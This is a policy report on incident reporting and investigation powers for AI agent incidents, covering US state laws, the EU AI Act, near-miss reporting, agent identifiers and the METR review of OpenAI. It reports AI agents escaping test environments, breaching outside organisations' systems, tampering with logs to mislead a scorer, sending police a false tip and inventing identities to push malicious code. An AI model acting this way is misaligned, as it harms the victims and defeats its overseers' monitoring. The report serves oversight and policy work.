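The NIST, NSA and CISA guidance recommends two practices that SB 53 and Article 55 do not require. The first, which the guidance lists as a separate practice, is coordinating with affected parties. Neither law requires a developer to tell an organisation that the developer's agent has breached it. The second is setting up channels through which outsiders can report incidents to the company. If OpenAI had a well-known channel of this kind in May, RubyGems could have asked whether the packages that agents were uploading had come from OpenAI. RubyGems would still have needed a reason to suspect OpenAI, and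 outside researchers took four months to find one.

A binding but long-delayed federal rule might help a little. It would implement the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. The rule would require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). CISA missed its September target for finalizing the rule. On 10 November, the rule was still awaiting White House review (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

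CIRCIA would require reports from victims, such as a power company whose computer systems an AI agent had broken into. The company might not know that the intruder was an AI agent or whose it was. But if the developer also had to report, officials could match the two accounts.

Companies also exchange some information among themselves. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes this from incident reporting. Information sharing is continuous, goes in several directions and is meant for collective learning, while an incident report is a formal notification to a designated public authority. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an information-sharing agreement. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the agreement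 covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to or manipulation of models, and capabilities that could do large-scale harm. An attack that a member's own agent carries out without instruction doesn't clearly fall under any of these, and the institute found it unclear how companies use the agreement in practice.

### Four incidents under the rules

The table applies the rules to four incidents from 2026. In one not yet discussed in this report, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. California officials have given their view of the Hugging Face attack, and the other entries are interpretations of the rules.

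| Incident | EU AI Act | State laws | US federal guidance (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Disputed | Not reportable, according to California | Reportable as a control incident |
| An Anthropic model enters three organisations' systems | Disputed | Probably not reportable | Reportable as a control incident |
| An OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare statistics portal | Disputed | Probably not reportable | Reportable as a control incident |
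| An Anthropic model sends police a false tip | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable as a control incident |

The entries in the state column would be the same in 2027, when the 72-hour deadlines begin, because the definition will hardly change. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

The false tip shows that a duty to report can depend on luck. If detectives had believed it and injured an innocent person during an arrest, Anthropic might have had to report a loss of control causing bodily injury, even though the model's behaviour and the weakness in Anthropic's testing would have been the same. Few such cases end in injury, so a law that requires reports only after an injury leaves regulators unaware of most of the cases that could have caused one.

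Deadlines would have helped in some of these cases if the incidents had been reportable. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach by 12 August. New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August, the EU code's five-day deadline on 17 August and California's on 27 August. OpenAI wrote to Australia on 10 September, two weeks after the latest of these. But the reports would have gone to officials in New York, Brussels or Sacramento, who would then have had to think of telling the Australian government.

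### Why California excluded the Hugging Face attack

According to GovAI, Californian officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. This fits the wording of SB 53. Nobody died or was physically injured, which rules out the parts of the definition covering loss of control and model weights. The damage was also far below $1 billion.

The deception part is less clear. The agents tampered with logs of their own actions to mislead an automated scorer, which was part of how OpenAI assessed them. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, so it would be hard to call it an evaluation meant to elicit deception. Someone could argue from these facts that the models used deceptive techniques to subvert their developer's monitoring.

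There are at least two replies. A scorer that marks answers may not count as "controls or monitoring", and the agents made little effort to hide from people. Officials would also have to find that the deception demonstrated a materially greater risk of a catastrophe on the scale the law describes. Ajeya Cotra's view that the attack was a major warning shot would support such a finding, while those who blame ordinary security failures would reject it.

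Under SB 53, the developer makes this judgement first. A company that reads the deception part narrowly will not report, and the state may never learn that a reportable incident might have occurred. California could reduce the problem by adding a trigger that requires less judgement, such as a model gaining access to another organisation's computer without being instructed to. A company could usually establish within days whether this had happened, and the Hugging Face, Medicare and three-organisation cases would all have qualified.

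### The EU's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, and both OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office decided that the documents were insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On security, the AI Office asked whether companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

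Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). They said that proceedings could begin in December but might slip to January, and that the Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations based in the EU.

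A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal case or accused either company of breaking the law, although news reports have called the inquiry an investigation since October.

### The dispute over testing

Any case will have to deal with Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Both incidents under inquiry happened during tests, and lawyers quickly questioned whether the Commission had authority over them. The Hugging Face attack involved two models, an internal prototype and one that OpenAI released afterwards. On a plain reading of Article 2(8), OpenAI has a good argument that the Act did not apply.

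The Commission has several possible answers. One is that the exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and OpenAI's agents did act on real systems. But the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment in order to gather data, and OpenAI meant its test to stay inside such an environment. The drafters probably had deliberate trials in mind, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool on patients, rather than an accidental escape.

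A better answer may lie in Article 55 itself, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources similarly saw the incidents as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research.

If the Commission takes that route, the case will be about whether the companies assessed their risks properly. It could end in a large fine without settling whether companies must report incidents like this one. Courts would probably need to decide that in another case, or the EU could amend the definition.

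The companies may also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for what they did in July 2026. The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face peaked. The Commission could reply that the duties already existed in July, or focus on how the companies have assessed and reduced the risk since August 2026.

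According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the central question is whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. There is a reasonable case for exempting experiments that affect mainly the people who run them, since a university shouldn't need the EU's permission for such research. But once an agent reaches other people's computers, its victims need the same protection whether or not the developer has started selling the model.

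### GovAI's seven recommendations

Kara's brief proposes changes to both the US state laws and the EU regime:

1. Require companies to report near misses as well as incidents.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of establishing which agent did something.
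5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which limit the legal consequences of reporting, to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they have done so, and spread the lessons across the industry.

The first two recommendations would have made the most difference to what governments heard in 2026. The second matters more in the EU than in California, because California's SB 53 has no general exemption for tests and excludes only deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit. The obstacle in California is the harm threshold, so the state would still need the first recommendation or something like it.

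The third and seventh address what should happen after a company reports an incident. OpenAI told the EU about the Hugging Face incident, but GovAI observes that the EU's rules do not require an outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. Other companies could therefore repeat the same mistake. METR and Redwood Research were able to investigate because OpenAI agreed to it, and the scope of their investigation was limited. GovAI says that this and other voluntary investigations identified concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered.

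Reporting rules depend on the fifth recommendation, because a company that deletes its agents' logs after 30 days could meet a strict reporting deadline and still have nothing useful to put in the report. OpenAI was able to find the Medicare breach in August because it still had its records from June.

Several of the recommendations would be expensive for companies, and the brief supports them mostly with evidence from a few months of incidents. Independent investigations need people with the right skills, who are scarce. But the first, second and fifth recommendations require relatively little from a company that already monitors its agents, so legislators could reasonably begin with those.

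### Near misses and the number of reports

Hoefer gives the usual argument for near-miss reporting, which is that near misses can help to show what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident shows what failed once. Enough near-miss reports would also show which safeguards catch problems and which behaviour looks alarming in tests but rarely leads to harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, alongside events that did harm, and adds that insurers could use the information to estimate risks.

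Under this definition, a near miss is any event that could have done harm but didn't. When a regime has a high harm threshold, that covers far more than agents stopped at the last moment. It might also include successful break-ins that injured nobody, so the EU and the US states could learn about incidents such as the Medicare breach through near-miss reports.

The main objection is the volume of reports. CyberScoop reports that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. If there were 2,000 in 90 days, or about 22 a day, and an official needed three hours to assess each one, the government would need eight or nine full-time staff. If near misses were ten times as common and companies reported each one separately, it would need more than 80 people, and most of their work would be on cases where safeguards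 had stopped the agent as intended.

Combining events with a common cause into one report, as the EU's financial rules do, would reduce this considerably. Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, but it had one set of causes, so the company would file one report instead of hundreds. That report would also be more informative, since the company would have to work out what connected the events.

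Companies may also report too much to protect themselves. If they face a high penalty for missing a reportable event but none for reporting a trivial one, a cautious company will report everything. In a proposal on its *All Governances Papers* page, Apollo Research compares the problem to how a company handles cyberattacks. If its definition of an incident is too narrow, the company misses attacks; if it is too broad, the security team wastes time; and if it is complicated, everyone is delayed while they decide whether it applies. The proposal would have developers notify government within 24 hours of discovering an incident that threatens national security.

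The best compromise is probably to treat the two kinds of event differently. Companies would have to send a short notice within a few days when an uninstructed action reaches an outside organisation. For near misses, they could send a quarterly count by type and cause, with a fuller description of the few that came closest to causing harm. A sudden rise in one category would give officials a reason to ask questions. Companies could report anything else through a voluntary channel. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* considers how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels might work together.

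A company that monitors its agents carefully will report more near misses than one that hardly looks, so a regulator or newspaper that ranked companies by their quarterly counts would penalize companies for monitoring well. Officials should read the counts alongside each company's monitoring coverage and treat a count of zero from a company with thousands of agents as a reason to inspect it.

### Safe harbours

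A near-miss report may describe a weakness that nobody outside the company knows about, so the company has more to lose by reporting it and less chance of being caught if it doesn't. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes addressing this with safe harbours that protect companies from legal liability arising from their reports. It also suggests that developers pay a sum before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith. For example, a developer that paid $50 million and got $10 million back each year would have a reason to keep reporting even in a year with embarrassing incidents.

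American aviation has a long-standing model in which pilots and others can report safety problems in confidence to a system run by NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not impose a penalty. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. That exclusion may be the most important feature to copy, because it stops people who have caused an accident from using a report to escape the consequences.

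Removing a company's name from an AI incident report would rarely hide its identity, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas a pilot who reports a mistake is usually one of thousands. Companies also choose how much to spend on containing their agents, so one that reports an incident may have saved money by skipping an expensive safeguard, which is probably not true of a pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway.

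For these reasons, a safe harbour should probably protect the report without changing the company's liability for the incident. A court could not use the company's notice as evidence against it, but the victim could still sue using server logs, witnesses and any other evidence it found. Protection could also depend on reporting quickly and correcting errors later, so a company that waited for a journalist to call would not be protected. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had a reason to write to Australia in August, and Australia would have kept its right to seek compensation.

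One objection is that this still rewards companies for doing what the law already requires. The objection has force where a regulator can discover incidents in other ways, such as through complaints from victims. It is weaker for near misses, which leave no victims and which regulators currently have little chance of finding. A government could reasonably start with a trial for near misses and check after a year or two whether reports had become more frequent and more candid. GovAI recommends a pilot, which seems right because so little is known about how AI companies would respond.

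### Security details in reports

A full incident report explains how an agent got past a company's defences, information that attackers could also use. A central government collection of reports from every developer would therefore be an obvious target. Publishing a report too early is also dangerous, because other companies may have the same weakness and need time to fix it.

SB 53 deals with part of this by exempting incident reports from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must instead publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. This protects companies' security, but a year is a long wait for other developers running the same kind of test.

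Cybersecurity agencies already label documents under the Traffic Light Protocol to show how widely recipients may share them. NIST, NSA and CISA gave their October guidance the most open label. A regulator could give a more restrictive label to technical findings that other developers need urgently. Those developers would get the warning within days, and the public could read a fuller account once the developers had fixed the problem.

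A company's first notice to government needs almost no sensitive detail. The company can report which outside organisation the agent reached, when, whether the activity has stopped, and whom to contact. It can keep the technical records on its own systems until officials have a secure way to receive them, as long as the law forbids it from deleting them in the meantime.

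## What regulators can find out without a company's report

A company may leave an incident out of its reports because it never noticed it, because it reads the legal threshold for reporting narrowly, or because it would rather not disclose it. Regulators can check for omissions in records held by the people and organisations an agent affected and by the companies whose computers it used. The developer has the fullest records, but officials need the developer's permission or a legal power to see them.

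### Reports from those affected

The victim of an intrusion by an AI system sometimes learns of it before the company that developed the system. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face had already worked out that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole intrusion and reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but it did not know whose system it was. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 automated actions spanning two and a half days, and that it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised what had happened.

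A victim's report can tell a regulator when the agent acted and which network addresses and accounts it used, and can include copies of whatever it left behind. The developer may have none of this, because its records can stop at the edge of its network. But the victim can't see the agent's instructions or how many other copies of the agent are running.

What regulators can find out without a company's report also depends on who the victim is. Hugging Face has security staff and used AI tools to analyse the attack. Nobody was watching the German wiki closely, and the Philadelphia police received a tip that looked like any other. During the UK AI Security Institute's July incident, an agent invented online identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Pinsent Masons reports that the maintainer caught the code and refused it. To the maintainer, these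 identities may have looked like ordinary pushy strangers, and few people would report such pressure to an AI regulator.

Regulators can also learn about incidents from users. According to Claw Times, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected nearly 700 cases of AI misbehaviour from posts on X between October 2025 and March 2026. Such posts rarely include full logs, but a regulator could follow them up as leads.

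A regulator could make victims' reports much more useful by sending the technical details to every major developer and requiring each to say within a few days whether its agents were involved. Only a handful of companies would have to answer. In May, for example, RubyGems could have supplied the names of the malicious packages and the upload times, and OpenAI could have searched its records for them. A developer might wrongly answer no, but if it later found the activity in its logs, the regulator would at least learn that the developer's searches were unreliable.

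### Identifiers for agents

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agent attribution" for finding out who deployed an agent. This is difficult because the evidence is split between two parties. The affected service can see what the agent did but not which account was behind it. The company that hosts the model has logs tied to an account, but it can't see what the agent did elsewhere, and an outside complaint doesn't let it quickly find the right session among millions. Techniques for recognising a model's output don't solve this, because at best they identify the model, which many customers share.

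An identifier carried by an AI agent would help regulators trace an action to its source. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposed giving each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, much as each Boeing 747 has its own registration. Regulators need this level of detail because one copy of a product may misbehave while thousands of others work normally.

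Suppose a bank registers its refund agent with a trusted issuer and receives a signed credential. The agent presents the credential whenever it contacts another organisation, which checks the signature and logs the identifier. If something goes wrong, that organisation gives the identifier to the regulator, which asks the issuer who holds it. The organisation never has to learn the bank's name. Similarly, Flanagan (2026) argues in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that a service can establish that an agent has permission to do something without necessarily knowing which individual gave that permission.

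Flanagan, who attended a recent meeting of the IETF, an internet standards body, reports that existing login standards have not always clearly distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it. Sub-agents make this harder, because a service may need to know about the agent it is dealing with, the agent that created it, or neither.

Few agents seem to identify themselves. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites the security company Arkose Labs, which found no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented in 97.7% of the agent sessions it considered legitimate. Arkose has a commercial interest in the subject and classified the sessions itself, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Governments have also made little progress in identifying their own agents. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs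 for AI Agents* (2026), the intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity.

Identifiers might not have helped much in the best-known incidents of 2026. Developers have little reason to give an identifier to an agent they expect to stay inside a test. A rule requiring identifiers would have to cover tests too, and even then an agent that found an unexpected way out might no longer carry its identifier.

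### When an agent carries no identifier

Some agents act through their user's own browser or app, so a website may be unable to tell them from ordinary customers. In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) advises public services not to rely on spotting agents, but to protect important actions with safeguards such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the result. The receipts would also give investigators a record of each important action, whether a person or an agent took it.

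*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that older kinds of evidence, such as login tokens and access keys, could also help trace an incident. Network addresses could too, though they may not reliably identify a single instance of an agent.

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent that is still active:

1. An authorised body, such as a police force, places a distinctive piece of text where the agent will read it. This could be a made-up reference number in a reply to the agent's message.
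2. It notes when the agent read the text.
3. It sends the text and a narrow time window to the companies that host models.
4. Each company searches its logs for that window, and the one that finds the text identifies the session and the account.

A short code is enough if the window is narrow. A host with 100 million sessions a day would have about 700,000 starting in any ten minutes. Even if every one of them happened to contain a random code of six letters and digits, the chance of an accidental match would be tiny:

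700,000 ÷ 36⁶ ≈ 0.03%

In their experiments, Chocron and colleagues found that detection was nearly perfect when the operator was not trying to avoid it. For operators who are trying to avoid it, the researchers use signals carried by the meaning of the text. An operator who removes these signals also removes information that the agent needs for its task.

The method can't trace an agent that has already finished, and it fails if the host has deleted its logs. It also depends on the host searching honestly. That is reasonable to expect when the host is looking for a customer's agent, but in the OpenAI incidents of 2026 the company was both host and operator, so it would have been searching for evidence against itself. Even so, a precise question with a deadline would probably have produced an answer in less time than the months RubyGems waited.

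### Records held by computing providers

An agent has to run on somebody's computers. If those computers are rented, the provider normally knows who pays for them, which machines the customer used and when. If a victim gives a regulator a network address and a time, the regulator can ask the provider which customer was using that address then.

A computing provider can tell a regulator only what it knows about its customers. In a 2023 paper listed by GovAI, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim propose that the US government ensure that computing providers run know-your-customer schemes, which banks already use to check who their customers are. For an AI regulator, the main benefit would be getting a real name for an account that might otherwise be traceable only to a disposable email address.

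These checks identify who rented a computer, which may not be who used it. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's agents compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face. If an agent uses somebody else's account, the checks will identify an innocent customer. Resellers add another layer between the provider and the user. If a developer has its own data centres, regulators have no outside provider to ask.

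A scheme aimed at large training runs would also miss most agents. California's law starts at 10²⁶ computing operations. A single chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second could run a small agent today, but would need more than 3,000 years to reach that total. Lowering the threshold far enough to cover such an agent would mean checking almost everyone who rents a computer.

Providers generally can't see what their customers' programs are doing, and hospitals and law firms depend on that privacy. A regulator should therefore use these records mainly to follow up a specific report. A request about one address during one hour takes little work to answer and exposes very little about anybody else.

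### Powers to demand documents and audit companies

A regulator can learn why an agent acted as it did, and whether the developer ignored earlier warnings, only from the developer's own records.

The EU has fairly strong powers to get information from AI companies. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and other information from providers of general-purpose models. If these are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information. But neither article mentions entering a company's premises. Regulators can test a model to see how it behaves now, but to reconstruct an incident they need logs that the company has to find and hand over.

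New York's new AI office can add transparency requirements by regulation (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), whereas California relies on existing agencies. According to Alston & Bird, the office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which can also charge fees and take enforcement action.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that authorities need investigative powers as well as rules about what reports must contain, because officials often won't know what to ask until something serious has happened. Existing state laws require reports to include little more than the date and a short summary. After the Hugging Face attack, Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how hard the test environment had been to escape, what the agents' instructions were, and whether similar incidents had happened before.

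Regular audits could uncover problems before an incident. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, that would require an annual independent audit of developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The largest developers, roughly five companies, would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier for ongoing assessment.

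It isn't clear what the auditors would measure. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework and found that the blueprint's third-party audits and risk evaluations relied on methods that do not yet exist. Auditors could begin with questions that existing methods can answer, such as whether the company kept the logs it promised and how long its staff took to open an alert. The auditors would be easier to trust if the regulator chose them, since an auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

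### Six days at OpenAI

The outside review of the Hugging Face attack is the best available example of what investigators can do when a company invites them in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent two days at OpenAI, from 29 to 31 July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in total.

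OpenAI chose the period the reviewers could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives this period as 7 to 13 July. METR puts the formal start at 26 June, though almost everything the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the agents' use of unsanctioned message boards in training since May and their compromise of more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

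The two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents had done and why. Six closely resembled questions METR had earlier suggested for any such investigation, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed. The reviewers could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. A regulator would want answers on all of these. An investigator free to follow the evidence back to May might have found the German wiki before outside researchers did.

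OpenAI first gave the reviewers about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the reviewers pointed out gaps, it provided a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The reviewers also received the contents of the agents' main message board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the model mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using that model too.

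The reviewers had two sets of records and could check one against the other. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that sent each one. From this sample, they concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This check is much better than relying on a company's assurance that its files are complete, although both sets came from OpenAI.

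OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The reviewers' private report contained more than 100 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. It also removed some context on how the main model was trained and used. In return, the reviewers could state at the top of the public report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation in the text, and they stated that it had not.

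METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. METR also acknowledged that its reviewers knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

The reviewers seem to have had some independence, since they published findings that embarrassed OpenAI and got more data when they asked for it. But OpenAI could have ended the arrangement or declined to repeat it, as one reader points out in a comment on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* posted on the forum LessWrong. The reader argues that a report on these terms is not independent in any sense, which seems too strong. OpenAI also engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate its own key findings, which is useful, but the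 company is still choosing who checks its work.

There was also too much evidence for the reviewers to read in full. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, a person reading 20,000 an hour would need about 65 working years to read all 1,300. The reviewers therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for much of the analysis. They found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. A public investigator should at least be able to use models from a different developer.

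### The powers of air accident investigators

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents. It is independent of the agency that regulates airlines, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the companies. Its position differs from that of the reviewers at OpenAI in almost every respect:

| | Outside review at OpenAI | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the investigation? | OpenAI, by invitation | The NTSB, under federal law |
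| Who sets its scope? | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed the questions | The NTSB |
| How do investigators get evidence? | OpenAI supplies it | They can enter the site, copy records, test parts and issue subpoenas |
| Who must preserve evidence? | Nobody, under the terms of the review | The aircraft's operator, until the NTSB takes custody |
| Who controls publication? | OpenAI could redact non-public information | The NTSB, within legal limits that protect trade secrets and cockpit recordings |
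| Can a court use the report in a suit for damages? | No special protection | No |

The NTSB still depends on industry expertise. It invites manufacturers and airlines to lend technical staff, who work under its direction, but it keeps out their lawyers and insurers. It can recommend changes but not order them, and the regulator decides whether to require them.

A statutory body for AI would need most of the same powers, with some changes. Preserving evidence is more urgent than after an aircraft accident, because a company's logs might be automatically deleted after 30 days. Within hours of the first report, the body should be able to order a company to keep its records, before anyone has decided whether a full investigation is worthwhile. The order should also cover a secure copy of the model, so that investigators can later test how it behaves in the same situation.

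Investigators would also need to copy logs directly, interview staff without their managers present, and look at earlier events that might share a cause. The company could object to a passage, but the investigating body would decide whether to publish it. The body would also need its own computing budget, because $400,000 for six days of analysis is far too much to accept from the company under investigation.

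AI incidents can be harder to notice and investigate than plane crashes. They may leave no obvious damage, and developers record different things in different formats, whereas airliners carry recorders built to a common standard. Until AI developers also share a standard, investigators will spend much of their time working out what the records mean. The body would also need authority to open an inquiry on modest evidence, such as a credible complaint from a victim, because requiring proof of serious harm would exclude most of the incidents in 2026.

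### Open-weight models

These powers are of little use when no company has logs to seize, as when people run an open-weight model on their own computers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) summarises a memo on this gap for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University. Matias and Zhang wrote the memo in response to New York's new law, which covers developers based on the money and computing power that went into training a model.

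Matias and Zhang argue that such thresholds can't account for agents. A modest model with access to a payment system may be more dangerous than a powerful one that only answers questions, so they would judge risk by a system's autonomy, its tools and where it is used. They also want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain.

A hospital might buy an AI agent for managing appointments from a small software company that built it on an open-weight model. If the agent starts cancelling appointments, the hospital can see the damage, and the software company knows which version it supplied and which other hospitals have it. The model's developer may not know that the product exists, so a reporting duty that applied only to the developer would produce no report. If the duty covered the hospital and its supplier, their reports could lead to a warning to every other customer.

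Small organisations may not know how to report, or may fear the consequences. Matias and Zhang recommend infrastructure that makes reporting easier, and note that nobody has yet agreed on standards for AI incident reports or for analysing them. Without standards, the hospital and its supplier might describe the same event so differently that officials would count it twice.

Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI. Chocron and colleagues include these hosts in their tracing method because each call to the model belongs to an account. Only models that people run on their own equipment fall completely outside the method.

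Open-weight models can misbehave too. In Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, Matias and Zhang report that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, escaped its test environment, according to cybersecurity researchers. The model did not break into anyone else's system. Matias and Zhang are more worried by a University of Toronto demonstration in June that publicly available models running locally could power a self-spreading program that adapts to each device it reaches. If someone released such a program, the first evidence would probably come from victims, and there might be no account to trace.

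### Counting the tools that agents use

Regulators can still watch what people build for agents, whichever model the agents run on. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, counted publicly available tools. A tool is a function that an agent can call, such as one that searches the web or sends a payment. Developers usually bundle several tools into a small program called an MCP server, named after the Model Context Protocol, the most widely used standard for connecting agents to tools.

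Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery, and found 73,338 possible servers. Removing duplicates, unrelated code and entries without clearly defined tools left 19,388 servers, with 177,436 tools in total. An AI model sorted the tools by whether they let an agent perceive, reason or act, by the kind of work they support, and by whether they limit the agent to one service or let it freely use something like a web browser. Fourteen human experts each checked 100 tools. They agreed with the model's choice between perceiving, reasoning and acting 81% of the time, and with its other labels less often.

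| Measure | Early in the period | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | About 4,900 (January 2025) | About 177,000 |
| Monthly downloads | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million |
| Share of downloads that let an agent act | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Share of downloads that are general-purpose | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers with signs of AI help in writing them | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

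Software and IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. About half of the downloads with a known location came from the United States, though the source of these figures has mostly Western users. Some numbers vary slightly between publications. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's shorter summary, *How are AI Agents used?*, gives the starting share of action tools as 24%.

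The institute did the work with the Bank of England, which wants early signs of how agents might affect payments. A jump from 47 to 1,578 payment servers gives the Bank a reason to ask banks and payment companies how they use such tools, though it doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. Many of these servers handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse. Stein recommends this kind of monitoring for early, exploratory questions, with surveys, interviews and usage data to follow.

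Downloads are a rough guide to use. Stein had figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and a download doesn't show that an agent ever called the tool. Private tools aren't counted. The method also becomes less informative as people switch to general-purpose tools, because an agent could use the same browser-control tool to book a train or empty a bank account. If agents start to write their own tools as they need them, there may be few published tools to count.

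### Privacy, trade secrets and staff

The information that would help an investigator could also reveal much about ordinary people. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline that sees only the booking learns little of this, but if the agent used the same identifier everywhere, somebody could piece together the rest. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could also use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

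One precaution would be to give an agent a different identifier for each service and let only the issuer link them, with legal approval. Chocron and colleagues take a similar approach to logs. The search happens inside the hosting company, and the authority doesn't see unrelated sessions. They would also restrict requests to authorised bodies, record each request and have someone review a match before anyone acts on it, since a false match could point to an innocent customer.

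A regulator could intrude less on privacy by starting with companies' internal tests, where most of the known incidents of 2026 happened and where the logs should contain few customer conversations. These logs would still need careful handling. Chocron and colleagues withheld the logs of their cybersecurity experiments because some contained personal information that they could not remove without distorting the data.

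Trade secrets are easier to deal with, because officials can read material without publishing it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that developers may redact their public transparency reports to protect trade secrets or security if they justify the redactions and keep records. An investigating body could apply the same rule but read the full text itself. It should examine the most sensitive material on secure equipment and copy as little as possible.

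Secrecy rules can also be too strict. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, even though a federal security agency might need that information most. By contrast, the EU's AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with other countries that have signed suitable agreements.

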